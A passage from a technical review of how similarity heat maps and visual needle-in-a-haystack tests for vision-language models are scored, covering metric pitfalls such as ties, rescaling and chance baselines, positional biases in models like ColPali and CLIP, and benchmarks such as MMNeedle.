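| NSS | 3.87 | 0 | 1.80 | 3.87 |

The nearly flat map wins on three of the benchmark's four metrics. Accuracy and Rank depend only on the order of the values, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. Distance depends only on the location of the peak, so map A does far worse than chance even though its needle has the third-highest value on the page. Score reflects the needle's higher similarity in map A, but not the two patches that exceed it. Energy share includes every patch, but this lowers map A's result because the 13 background patches hold two thirds of its total. Under IoU, either map can win or the two can tie, depending on where the tester sets the threshold.

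AUC and NSS don't reveal the flatness either. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that AUC doesn't change if the order of the values is preserved, and that NSS doesn't change if the map is shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive one. Map B is a perfect one-patch map compressed into a range of 0.01, so it still gets the highest NSS possible with 16 patches.

Whether map B is any good depends on whether the needle's lead of 0.01 over the best other patch is stable. If saving the page at a lower image quality shifted every similarity at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02, map B's peak would stay on the needle only about one time in seven. A benchmark can check stability by reporting this lead (0.01 for map B and −0.05 for map A) and by rerunning each page with slight changes to the image.

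How the map is rescaled before scoring matters just as much. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure that rescales each heat map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. On map B, this sets the needle to 1 and every other patch to 0, which raises the energy share from 0.065 to 1.00. Map A's share rises only from 0.10 to 0.30. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) divides by the largest value without subtracting the smallest, which leaves the energy share of both maps unchanged. The choice of method matters little for gradient maps, whose lowest values are already close to zero, but it matters a great deal for similarity maps, whose background patches often have high, nearly equal values. Heat-map software that stretches its colours between a map's lowest and highest values has the same visual effect as the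 first procedure, and would show map B as one bright patch on a dark background.

The metrics also give conflicting results on real heat maps. *Playing the Network Backward* compared explanation methods on ViT-B/16, an image classifier that uses 16-pixel patches. KernelSHAP, which blanks out regions of the image and records how the output changes, had the best pointing-game result, 0.961. But its energy share was only 0.565, lower than that of five other entries in the paper's main comparison.

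### Similarity values from different models

Score is the benchmark's only metric that uses the size of the similarities, and it is the least suitable for comparing models. In Zimmermann and Boussard's plots for pages of repeated words, the needle's similarity in Gemma 3 clusters around 0.03 to 0.04, while most of ColQwen2's values are several times higher. Unlike the retrieval models, Gemma 3 was never trained to give a word and a matching patch similar vectors, so its similarities have a different scale, and the gap doesn't mean that it is several times worse at finding words. A needle with a Score of 0.04 in a Gemma 3 map might stand out far more from the rest of the map than one with 0.30 in a ColQwen2 map.

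NSS solves this by expressing the map's value at the needle in standard deviations from the map's mean. However, the maximum NSS rises with the number of patches or tokens in the grid, *n*. For a one-patch needle it is √(*n* − 1), which is about 32 for ColPali's 1,024 patches and 16 for Gemma 3's 256 tokens. A comparison should therefore report each model's NSS as a fraction of its maximum, or use AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 on every grid.

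### Tied maxima

When several patches share the highest value, the metric needs a rule for ties. The benchmark's Rank counts only patches with a strictly higher value than the needle's, so a constant map gets a perfect 0 at every needle position. Accuracy on the same map depends on how the software breaks ties. Common array libraries return the first of several equal maxima, so the constant map scores a hit when the needle is in the top left corner and a miss everywhere else. A tester could easily mistake this for a spatial bias in the model.

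Ties can easily occur because many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between 0.25 and 0.5, its neighbouring values are about 0.002 apart, so 1,024 patches can have the same few scores.

To correct Rank for ties, the tester counts each tied patch as half a patch. A constant 4 by 4 map then scores 0.47, which is exactly chance. For Accuracy, the tester can split the credit between ties, so a map with four tied peaks, one of them on the needle, scores 0.25.

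The rule for handling tied pixels can change published rankings. KernelSHAP and the similar method LIME first divide a photograph into irregular regions called superpixels. *AttributionLab* (2023) explains that LIME computes one value per superpixel and gives it to every pixel inside, so all the pixels in the highest-scoring superpixel tie for the map's maximum. The usual software counts a hit if any of those pixels touches the object.

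*Playing the Network Backward* measured how much this rule is worth, using 565 photographs with pixel-level outlines of the objects. On ViT-B/16, the tied region had a median size of 1,031 pixels for KernelSHAP and 1,104 for LIME, about 2% of the image. Most of the methods that trace the output back through the network had a single highest pixel. The paper then replaced the tie rule with a random draw of one pixel from the tied region. As a further check, it averaged every map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels and played the game again:

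| Method | Any tied pixel may hit | One tied pixel, drawn at random | After averaging over 16 × 16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| TIBAV | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| LRP-γ | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| AttnLRP | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.926 |

LRP-γ and AttnLRP pass the output score back through the network layer by layer. The random draw does not affect them, but it moves KernelSHAP from first place to fifth among the 16 entries. KernelSHAP fell by a similar amount on two other classifiers, from 0.954 to 0.826 on VGG-16 and from 0.965 to 0.825 on ResNet-50. The TIBAV result matters most for needle tests because TIBAV produces one value per patch, much like a similarity map. Its nine-point drop comes from patches that lie only partly on the object. An aligned needle avoids this problem because its patch contains nothing else.

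Some methods produce no usable maximum. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) produces masks in which each pixel is either in or out. For the pointing game, it adds up masks of four different sizes and blurs the sum with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 9% of the image's shorter side. This gives a clear peak, but on a ColPali page that standard deviation would be nearly three patches, enough to merge a needle with its neighbours.

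### Coarse maps

The table also shows a problem besides ties with comparing maps of different resolution. Averaging over larger cells raises LRP-γ's score from 0.873 to 0.968, because it smooths away isolated bright pixels that lie off the object. A method with a coarse map has this smoothing built in. So the original pointing game favoured KernelSHAP through both the tie rule and the size of KernelSHAP's regions.

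Nishankar and colleagues found a similar distortion in sparseness, a measure of how much a map concentrates its value in a few places. LIME had the highest sparseness of the methods they ran on all eight networks, between 0.76 and 0.90. They warn against reading this as a sign of quality, because larger units, such as superpixels or the cells of a 7 by 7 grid, can make a map look more concentrated.

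Testers can compare maps of different resolutions more fairly by converting them to the same grid before scoring. In a needle test, for example, they could average ColPali's 32 by 32 map over two-by-two blocks. This gives 256 cells, the same number as Gemma 3, so both models have the same chance of hitting the needle by luck. But averaging combines the value of a one-patch needle with those of its three neighbours, so it may hide a precise hit by ColPali. Taking the highest value in each block keeps the hit, but also any stray peak nearby. It seems best to publish results both at each model's own resolution and on the common grid, since the first matters to a user who wants to find a single word.

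### Large targets

A heat map's peak is more likely to land in a large target by chance, which can make pointing-game scores misleading. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods for making heat maps on eight image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a dataset with a pixel-level mask for each object. For the pointing game, they drew the smallest rectangle that fit around each mask. These rectangles covered 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61.

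On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92, so the pointing game barely separated them. Grad-CAM, a widely used method that combines a network's late feature maps with gradients, scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the other networks. The researchers then rescored six of the methods by the share of each map's energy that falls inside the exact mask, which is 0.18 for a random map. Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fell to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, a method based on the variance of gradients, now tied with or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM did worst on EfficientViT-B2 by both metrics, scoring 0.55 in the pointing game and 0.27 by energy share.

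This is good evidence that a rectangle around the object is too easy a target, but weaker evidence about how much of the drop from 1.00 to about 0.55 comes from replacing the rectangle with the exact mask, because the researchers changed the metric at the same time. A pointing game on the exact mask would have separated the two effects. Grad-CAM's maps also start as 7 by 7 grids on several of these networks, and cells of 32 by 32 pixels can't follow an object's outline, so some of the energy has to fall outside the mask.

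A simple way to remove the head start is to state each result as a fraction of the possible improvement over chance:

$$\text{corrected result}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

After correction for chance, Grad-CAM's pointing-game score falls from 0.93 to 0.82 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.70 to 0.23 on the smaller EfficientViT-B1. On EfficientViT-B2, it falls from 0.55 to −0.15, which is worse than guessing.

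The pointing game's saturation may also have affected one of the study's main conclusions. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network by their pointing game scores and found an average correlation of only 0.35 between networks, where 1 means identical order. They conclude that a method's success on one type of network doesn't reliably carry over to another. Grad-CAM's collapse on EfficientViT supports this. But where most methods score above 0.90, tiny differences determine their order, and this alone would lower the correlation.

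Other researchers have made the game harder instead of correcting the result. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) uses the game's "difficult" subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and an object of another class is present. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses an extended version that evaluates all the points that make up a chosen share of the map's energy, not just the highest. A random map scored near zero on this version. The Grid Pointing Game tiles several pictures into one image, which fixes the target's share of the area in advance.

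A random peak rarely hits a one-patch needle, which covers a tenth of a percent of ColPali's grid. Chance hits become a problem when the target is a paragraph or a table on a real page. If a table fills half the page, a random peak hits it 50% of the time.

The safest practice is to report a random control next to every result, as *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) does for video. *READ* tests whether a map over the frames of an instructional clip picks out the step in which the action takes place. Its own method puts the map's peak inside the right step (a hit) in 53% to 59% of clips, compared with 44% to 52% for a random map. The method's energy share is about 0.60, against 0.50 for the random map, and the IoU of its top quarter of frames is about 0.24, against 0.17 or 0.18. The method does modestly better than chance on all three metrics. The random control's hit rate varied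 by almost eight percentage points between runs for different model sizes, so smaller gaps between two methods' hit rates may mean little.

### Several needles and one peak

Zimmermann and Boussard's formulas treat several separate needles the same way as one word that spans several patches. A good result on any one patch is enough for a good score on Accuracy, Rank or Distance.

This is reasonable for a single word, which a model can recognise from any of its fragments, but not for two separate pieces of evidence, such as a figure in a table and the footnote that qualifies it. Suppose the figure has a similarity of 0.45, the footnote 0.10 and the rest of the page 0.20. The map has missed the footnote completely, yet it gets a perfect Accuracy, Rank and Distance. Only Score, at 0.275, reflects the miss, and that number alone doesn't show what went wrong.

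*Playing the Network Backward* reports the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that lies on the object. A tester could adapt this metric by taking as many of the highest-scoring patches as there are needles and computing the share that lies on needles. In the example, the two highest-scoring patches are the figure and a piece of background, so the result is 0.5. The tester can also compute Rank for each needle separately, leaving the other needles out of the count. The figure then gets 0 and the footnote gets nearly 1, which shows that the map missed the footnote.

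### Averages over positions

An average Accuracy of 0.50 could mean that a map finds the needle half the time wherever it is, or that it always finds it in the top half of the page and never in the bottom half. The benchmark's plots by position show this difference, which the average hides. In ColPali's plots for the black patch, Accuracy is 0 at every position, while Rank runs from 0.01 to 0.98. A Rank of 0.01 means that only about ten of the 1,024 patches have higher values than the needle, so at some positions the map very nearly finds it. At a Rank of 0.98, almost every other patch on the page has a higher value.

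Testing every position also prevents a map from scoring well just by favouring the centre. People tend to look at the middle of a photograph, so a blob in the centre predicts their gaze quite well whatever the photograph shows. Bylinskii and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.78 for such a blob, almost as good as the 0.80 they got by using one person's gaze to predict other people's. Shuffled AUC corrects for this by comparing the target with places where people looked in other photographs, and the blob's score drops to 0.51. A needle test that uses every position equally often doesn't need the correction, because any map that stays the same regardless of the page will average exactly chance on Accuracy, AUC, NSS and energy share.

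Distance favours maps that peak in the middle of the image, because the middle is never very far from anything. On a 32 by 32 grid, a map that always peaks there has an average Distance of about 0.28, compared with 0.38 for a random peak. For the same reason, the expected Distance for a random peak is about 0.28 when the needle is in the middle and 0.54 when it is in a corner. If Distance gets worse towards the edges, the cause may therefore be geometry alone, and the tester should subtract the expected value at each position before calling the pattern a bias.

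Counting where the peaks fall, regardless of the needle's position, can reveal a real preference for certain places. Trędowicz and colleagues did this for 300 video clips of 16 frames each. With no preference, each frame would hold the maximum in about 6% of clips, but the first frame held it in 87% for Layer-CAM and 67% for MambaLRP. Their own method also peaked in the first frame more often than expected on this dataset, in 28% of clips. The equivalent for a page is a grid showing how often each patch was the peak over the whole sweep. If every patch is the peak equally often, the map's errors don't come from a preference for a fixed spot, though the map may still be wrong most of the time.

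## Where do models find the needle, and where do they lose it?

Zimmermann and Boussard tested ColPali v1.2, ColQwen2 v1.0 and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which Google did not train for retrieval. The models' maps found the needle more often on pages that looked more like printed documents. This largely reverses the paper's ranking of its four kinds of page, which runs from a black square on white as the easiest to a word among lorem ipsum as the hardest. ColPali's map never peaked on the black square.

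### Results by kind of page

Further up the ladder, accuracy was higher, and when a map missed, its peak tended to lie closer to the needle. Zimmermann and Boussard publish the averages only as points on a chart, so the direction of the trend is clearer than its size. They conclude that similarity maps work best on images that resemble the model's training data. The differences between the models fit this conclusion. Gemma 3 did best on pages with a single word, while ColPali and ColQwen2, which their developers trained on document pages, did better on pages full of text.

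ColPali's Rank improved steadily over the four datasets, but part of the first improvement, from square to word, may come from the larger target. A word that covers several patches gets a better Rank by chance than a one-patch square does. If the font stayed the same, target size does not explain the later improvements.

ColQwen2's accuracy rose from one dataset to the next, but its Rank got worse until the lorem ipsum pages, where Rank improved sharply. As Rank worsened, the peak hit the needle more often, but when it missed, more patches scored above the needle. Zimmermann and Boussard suggest that scores rise across the whole map, including in irrelevant places. A user can therefore trust the brightest spot more, but the rest of the colouring less.

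The plots by position show that some of these results are modest. On pages where a single word was the only mark, ColQwen2's accuracy ranged from 0 to 0.50 depending on where the word was, so its average was at most 0.50. On the black-square pages, accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.00, but the image for a given position is identical in every run, so each position should score either 0 or 1.00.

### ColPali and the black square

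ColPali's accuracy on the black square was zero at every position. Zimmermann and Boussard still describe a strong signal because the square, though never the top patch, ranks among the highest. Their plot supports this for only part of the page, since Rank varies from 0.01 to 0.98 and the square's similarity drops below zero at some positions.

A range gives only the extremes, so the claim could still hold for most of the page if the bad values all lie in one small area. The average Rank over all positions, or the share of positions with a Rank below 0.05, would show whether it does.

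ColPali's peak never hit the square, but at some positions it lay within two patches of it. The lowest distance in the plot is 0.0, rounded to one decimal, and one step on a 32 by 32 grid is about 0.02 of the diagonal. A metric that accepted neighbouring patches might have counted some of these misses as hits.

The map does poorly along the borders of the page and in an O-shaped group of patches near the bottom-left corner. Zimmermann and Boussard trace the O to the output of the vision encoder, which they call faulty in that region. When they average the 1,152 numbers in each patch vector and plot the averages as an image, the same region stands out, even on the ordinary page about Kazakhstan's oil.

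The picture shows that the oddity appears early, before the language model processes the patches and before any query exists, but it may not be a fault. A few large numbers in a vector can shift its average, and patches with unusual vectors can be harmless. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) took the visual tokens with unusually long vectors, about 1% of the total in LLaVA-1.5, and replaced them with an average vector. The 7-billion-parameter model's score for drawing boxes around objects fell only from 35.3% to 35.1%. LLaVA-1.5 uses a different encoder from ColPali, so this result is only a reason for caution. The published position plot for ColPali covers only the black square. A direct test would put words in the O-shaped region of a text-filled page and check whether ColPali ranks that page lower in a search.

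ColQwen2 also has trouble mainly in the bottom left, but the pattern is different. On the black-square pages, its results form a grid, with very high similarity at certain squares. On single-word pages, they change gradually towards the bottom-left corner. Zimmermann and Boussard call this a strong spatial bias. They suggest that the effects in both models could come from how the models encode position, the training data, or constraints of the architecture, but they do not test these explanations.

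### Related distractors

One experiment filled pages with copies of a distractor word that was either close in meaning to the needle or unrelated to it. The table shows how much higher or lower each average is when the distractor is related than when it is unrelated. A higher Rank is worse. The last column converts the change in Rank into patches, assuming a 27 by 27 grid for ColQwen2.

| Model | Change in mean Score | Change in mean Rank | Patches scoring above the needle |
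|---|---|---|---|
| ColPali | −0.0974 | +0.0318 | about 33 more, of 1,024 |
| ColQwen2 | +0.0153 | +0.0865 | about 63 more, of 729 |
| Gemma 3 | +0.0114 | −0.144 | about 37 fewer, of 256 |

The two retrievers did somewhat worse with related distractors, and Gemma 3 did better. Zimmermann and Boussard suggest that the retrievers did worse because similar words are more confusing. They propose that training for late interaction teaches a model to match single tokens, which makes the model easier to mislead with a similar word.

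ColQwen2's numbers fit this account well. The needle's similarity rose slightly but its Rank got worse, as expected if the query word also matched the related distractors more closely. ColPali's numbers are harder to explain, since the needle's similarity fell by almost 0.1, and a related distractor elsewhere on the page would not necessarily lower it. The needle's visual token includes information from its surroundings, so the distractors could have changed it. But the simplest explanation may be that the needles were different words. The experimenters drew the ten related pairs and the ten unrelated pairs separately, so both the needles and the distractors differed between the groups.

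Moving each pair around the page produces thousands of images, but each group still has only ten pairs. One or two words that ColPali reads badly could account for much of a difference this small, and the paper gives no margin of error for the changes. A better design would keep "quiet" as the needle and change only the distractor, from "noisy" to an unrelated word.

Gemma 3's improvement is the largest change in Rank and the least explained. Zimmermann and Boussard suggest that a model without retrieval training produces fewer false matches. That could explain why related distractors did no harm, but not why they helped. Gemma 3 also differs from the retrievers in its language model, grid and token size, so it is a poor control for the effect of retrieval training. PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, the base models of ColPali and ColQwen2, would be much better controls.

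### The model, the map or the page?

Low accuracy could mean that the model didn't detect the needle, that the map didn't show what the model had detected, or that the page was too unlike the training data for the result to tell us much. The benchmark scores only cosine similarity maps, so it can't distinguish these explanations on its own. The paper recommends gradients, occlusion and other attribution methods over cosine similarity, but doesn't test any of them on its four datasets. Its theoretical case against similarity maps may be right, but the experiments don't show that another kind of map would have located the needle.

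The rise in accuracy from squares to text suggests that the unfamiliar page partly explains the failure on squares. ColPali's map never peaks on a black square, but the model does find words on a crowded page, and the *ColPali* paper shows a map for "hour" that highlights the right words in a real document. Qiao and colleagues likewise concluded that the model is sensitive to variation in the documents. A query about a black square is also unusual for a system built to search PDFs.

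The map probably accounts for some of the misses too. If ColPali stores information about the black square in a blank patch, the page can still rank first in the search while the map counts as a miss. One could test this by having ColPali rank the page with the square against an entirely white one. If it reliably ranks the right page higher, the model has registered the square and the map has failed to show where it is. Gemma 3 is easier to check because one can ask it for the row and column.

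But neither explanation accounts for the differences within a page. An unfamiliar page is equally unfamiliar wherever the square is, and the map uses the same formula at every position. When one position gives a Rank of 0.01 and another 0.98, some part of the model must process the two positions differently.

### Position effects in other tests

Dependence on position also appears in models that answer questions in words, not only in similarity maps. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) drew a single object on a plain background divided into 9 by 9 cells. They combined four shapes, six colours and three surface finishes into 72 objects and placed each one in each of the 81 cells in turn, for 5,832 scenes. They asked five models about the object's properties and position, with a fixed list of possible answers.

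The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT named the shape correctly in 97% of scenes overall, but in only 83% when the object was in one top corner and 90% when it was in the other. In the lower part of the scene it was right almost every time. When asked whether the surface was matte or glossy, it did best near the centre, at 81%, and fell to 45% towards the corners, no better than guessing. Where this model does worst therefore depends on the question.

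Other models also did worse in some positions. Molmo was nearly perfect on shape except in the top-right corner, and Qwen2-VL's few errors on colour were more common in the bottom row. An average of 98% or 99% doesn't show these patterns, although they matter less when errors are so rare.

The question "Where is the yellow star?" gave much lower scores. Over all objects, Molmo chose the right one of nine regions 62% of the time and Qwen2-VL 61%, while CLIP, a model that matches whole images with captions, scored 14%, where chance is 11%. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement about what the position words mean. People scored 73% when Rizzoli and colleagues asked them about the yellow star, partly because people use "centre" for a narrower strip than the benchmark does, which divides the image into equal thirds. The benchmark by Zimmermann and Boussard avoids this ambiguity by checking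 a patch number.

Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*. They tested 17 models of the CLIP family on What'sUp, a set of photographs showing one object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The models had to choose which of four answers described what was in the picture, and the right answer named both objects. When the smaller object was on the furniture, and so near the middle of the picture, accuracy was between 17.5 and 56.0 percentage points higher than when it was elsewhere. One model fell from 65.7% to 10.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have favoured a wrong answer, such as the one naming only the furniture.

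But an object on a table differs from one beside it in more than its distance from the centre. To isolate position, Chew and colleagues built a second test, GRID, in which they pasted small pictures of fixed size onto textured backgrounds, either in the central cell of a 7 by 7 grid or in the outer ring. They report the smallest pictures in detail for four models:

| Model | What'sUp, centred (%) | What'sUp, off-centre (%) | What'sUp gap (points) | GRID gap (points) |
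|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 55.2 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 41.6 | 3.8 |

When size is controlled, the average gap shrinks from 36 points to about 3.5. The model with the largest gap on the photographs has the smallest on GRID, and vice versa. GRID is hard at this size, with average accuracies of 25.5% in the centre and 22.1% in the ring, which leaves less room for a gap. But the gap is also smaller relative to centred accuracy, at about an eighth on GRID compared with nearly half on the photographs. These models do seem to have a centre bias, but most of the effect on What'sUp must have other causes, such as how the two objects relate to each other.

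Studies also disagree about the direction of the bias. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, cut images into seven segments, kept one, moved it through all seven positions and filled the rest with a uniform colour. They measured how often Long-CLIP, a CLIP variant, still retrieved the right caption. Five of the seven segments gave the best retrieval when placed at the beginning or end of the image, although the middle of a photograph usually holds the most useful content. A model can therefore depend most on the centre of ordinary photographs because photographers put things there, even if it doesn't process the centre any better. The two studies may have found different patterns because one moved a small whole object and the other moved a slice of a photograph.

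*From Bias to Balance* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing for a needle among distractors. The researchers took 10,000 captioned pictures, placed each in a 3 by 3 grid with eight unrelated ones, and moved it through all nine positions. The model had to say whether any of the nine pictures matched the caption. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy ranged from 55.2% to 77.6% depending on the position. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ranged from 77.6% to 85.1%, with its three lowest scores all in the right-hand column. Accuracy varied by about four points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and by less than two for the 32-billion-parameter version.

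Every composite contains the matching picture, so "yes" is always correct and the test measures how readily a model answers yes. A model that always did so would score 100%, which makes the averages uninformative. The differences between positions are still useful because the caption and the nine pictures stay the same.

### Where the bias enters

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the stage at which the key picture's position starts to affect the model. They divided each of 180 composites into 400 regions, masked the regions in white one at a time, and recorded how much the model's output changed. The regions with the most effect on the output moved with the key picture. They also pasted single pictures onto a white background and measured how similar the visual features passed to the language model were to the caption. The similarity was almost constant across the nine positions. They conclude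 that the vision encoder represents the picture equally well at every position, and that the bias arises later, in the language model.

The masking test is limited evidence about the encoder because it measures the final output. It shows that information from the key picture gets through the whole model, but not how well the encoder alone handles it. The similarity test does examine the encoder's side, but it uses no distractors, and it averages over features, so a single cosine might miss differences between them. Together, the tests make a gross failure of perception unlikely in these models, but they don't rule out a small loss that the language model then amplifies.

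The suspected cause is rotary position embedding, which most language models use to represent word order. It rotates each token's vector by an angle that depends on the token's position in the sequence, so the attention between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. An image enters the model as a long sequence of tokens, some closer to the question than others. Zhu and colleagues gave all the image tokens the same position number, without retraining the model. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose above 96% at every image location, and its spread across locations fell from 22 points to half a point.

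This would be strong evidence if the test included composites without a match. Without them, the change may only have made LLaVA-NeXT answer yes almost every time, which would also remove the spread. Gemma 3 improved less, and Qwen2.5-VL, which was already fairly even, got slightly worse. There is also evidence that distance from the question isn't the cause. Accuracy didn't follow distance, and a bias at distant positions was stronger at low resolution, where the token sequence is shorter.

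Chew and colleagues instead blame pooling, the step that condenses an image into one vector. In their attention maps, the pooled vector draws mainly on the centre of the image, while the vectors of individual patches still contain information about an object at the edge. They changed the last layer so that the pooled vector relies more on the patches, and off-centre accuracy on What'sUp rose by 8.9 points on average. But accuracy on centred objects rose too, and the gap between centred and off-centre objects on GRID stayed at about 3.4 points. The change is a weak test of their explanation because it keeps the patches' relative weights the same, so it couldn't have moved attention from the centre to the edge.

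Whatever its role in CLIP, pooling can't explain the results for ColPali and ColQwen2, which never condense the page into one vector.

Training data is the hardest possible cause to test, since doing so usually means training a new model. Wu and Albreiki retrained Long-CLIP on captions with the sentences in random order, so that the first sentence no longer tended to be the most informative. Moving the first segment of a caption to the end then lowered retrieval accuracy by 20 points, compared with 30 before retraining, so the training data explained only part of the bias. No study covered here has run a similar test with images, for example by randomly shifting the content of the training pictures.

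Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, placed two pictures side by side and found that Qwen2.5-VL described the left one first in 97% of cases. A model tuned on Arabic, which is read from right to left, did the same. They also found no rule to start on the left in the instructions given to the annotators of two large datasets. These findings don't rule out training data as the cause, because annotators may well start on the left without being told to, and the Arabic model was tuned from an existing model that may already have had the same habit. The order of a description also doesn't show that the model sees the left side better.

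CIVET allows a more useful comparison between LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo, which both start from CLIP's vision encoder. Both sizes of LLaVA-NeXT do worst on shapes in the top corners, while Molmo is nearly perfect everywhere except in one cell in the top-right corner. The shared weak spot could come from the encoder, but most of the difference between the models probably comes from what their developers did afterwards. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because Molmo's developers also retrained the encoder, while LLaVA-NeXT's developers trained only the layer that connects the encoder to the language model.

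ColPali's O-shaped region is already visible in the encoder's output, so it doesn't fit Zhu and colleagues' account of their models. ColQwen2's gradient could have arisen at either stage, and there is no reason to expect the two patterns to have the same cause.

### How position survives inside the model

A visual token's place in the sequence is fixed, but the model can use it only if it affects the model's activations. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 to predict a token's row and column from its vector. The classifiers worked well in the early layers of the vision encoder, but by the last layers the position information had largely disappeared, apart from a strong signal at the four corners of the image. The information reappeared inside the language model and peaked around layer 12 or 13 in the two sizes of LLaVA and layer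 7 in InternVL. The team infers that the language model uses the corners to identify where each row of the image begins and ends, and so rebuilds the grid from a single line of tokens.

With all image tokens shuffled before they reached the language model, InternVL's score for drawing a box around a named object fell from 72.6% to 4.7%, while its score for listing the objects in the picture only slipped from 83.3% to 81.2%. A model can therefore recognise the objects in an image without being able to locate them. Shuffling only the tokens inside the object hardly affected the boxes drawn by LLaVA but cut InternVL's box-drawing score to 37.7%. So the order of those tokens matters in InternVL, although the researchers take the LLaVA result to mean that the tokens mark out a region and that their order within it is irrelevant.

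The loss of position in the encoder may not be universal either, since *Can't Find Waldo* found clear traces of position information in the late encoder layers of Qwen2-VL. Needles may also be hard to find in places where position is well encoded. Position can be read most reliably from LLaVA's tokens at the corners and edges, whereas ColPali's map does badly along the borders. Running the same classifiers on ColPali before and after its language model, with the needle inside and outside the O-shaped region, would show whether position information breaks down in that region or whether only the match with the query does.

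## What do needle tests that score only the model's answer show?

In most visual needle tests, the tester hides something in an image, a video or a set of photographs, asks the model about it and marks the answer, without producing a heat map. This works even for commercial models whose internal vectors outsiders cannot inspect. How much a right answer shows about location depends mostly on the question. If the question asks for a row and column number, the answer itself gives a location, but a yes-or-no question can be answered correctly by luck half the time.

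### Text laid over a picture

The simplest visual needle is a line of text. *Visual Haystacks* describes how Google demonstrated Gemini 1.5 in 2024 by laying a sentence containing a "secret" over one frame of a long video and asking the model for the secret. A model can't easily guess an arbitrary word, so a right answer shows that it read the frame. It doesn't show that the model can identify which frame held the text or where in the frame the text was. The demonstration also had only one test case. Models soon scored close to 100% on tests of this kind, so the scores did little to distinguish them.

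The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a newer version of the test, in which the needle is a whole frame that holds the evidence for a question. At one frame per second, the 235-billion-parameter model scored 100% on videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% on videos of about two hours, or some 7,200 frames. The Qwen team describes the needle frame as "semantically salient", so it may stand out from the rest of the video, much as Zimmermann and Boussard's black square stands out from its page.

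Reading the needle gets much harder when the haystack is also text. *VTCBench* turns long texts containing a hidden fact into page images and asks the model for that fact. In one set of results, a text-only model, Qwen3-8B, answered 96.8% of questions about texts of 32,000 tokens. When the texts were shown as images that took up about half as many tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 69.5%, GPT-5 61.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 38.6% when the images held 2.55 text tokens per visual token instead of 2. This tighter packing made no difference on texts of 1,000 tokens, so the difficulty comes from dense text and a long haystack together. A perfect score on one large caption in a video is therefore weak evidence that a model can find a footnote in a report.

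### Naming the image, row and column

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Needle in a Haystack*, built a test called MMNeedle in which the model must state where a photograph is. They took photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with captions and labelled objects, shrank each to 256 by 256 pixels, and stitched them into square grids with one, two, four or eight photographs to a side. The model receives either one or ten of these stitched images and the caption of a single photograph. It must reply with the image number, row and column of that photograph, or with −1 if no photograph matches the caption. The right reply is −1 for half of the dataset.

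The scoring has three levels. Existence accuracy measures only whether the model correctly identifies the photograph as present or absent. Index accuracy requires the right image number, and exact accuracy requires the right image, row and column.

With *M* images and *N* photographs along each side of the grid, a blind guess at the cell is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{M \cdot N^2}$$

With ten images of 4 by 4 photographs, a random guess at both the image and the cell is right 1/160 of the time, or about 0.6%, while a guess at the image alone is right 10% of the time. The table gives the ten-image results for GPT-4o, the best model in the study. The fifth column divides exact accuracy by index accuracy to show how often the model named the right cell when it had identified the right image.

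| Grid in each image | Chance of the right cell (%) | Right image (%) | Right image and cell (%) | Right cell, given the right image (%) | Correct "not there" replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 10 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 100 | 89.4 |
| 2 × 2 | 2.5 | 87.2 | 81.8 | 94 | 34.8 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.6 | 45.0 | 26.9 | 60 | 1.3 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.2 | 17.8 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.2 |

GPT-4o's score of 26.9% is low, but it is 43 times what guessing would give, so the model must have located many of those photographs. A yes-or-no test could not show this as clearly.

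Crowding more photographs into one image seems to lower scores far more than adding images does. GPT-4o scored 83.0% on a single 4 by 4 image, which holds 16 photographs, and 81.8% on ten 2 by 2 images, which hold 40. On a single 8 by 8 image, which holds 64, it scored 19.0%. The number of photographs therefore doesn't explain the decline by itself.

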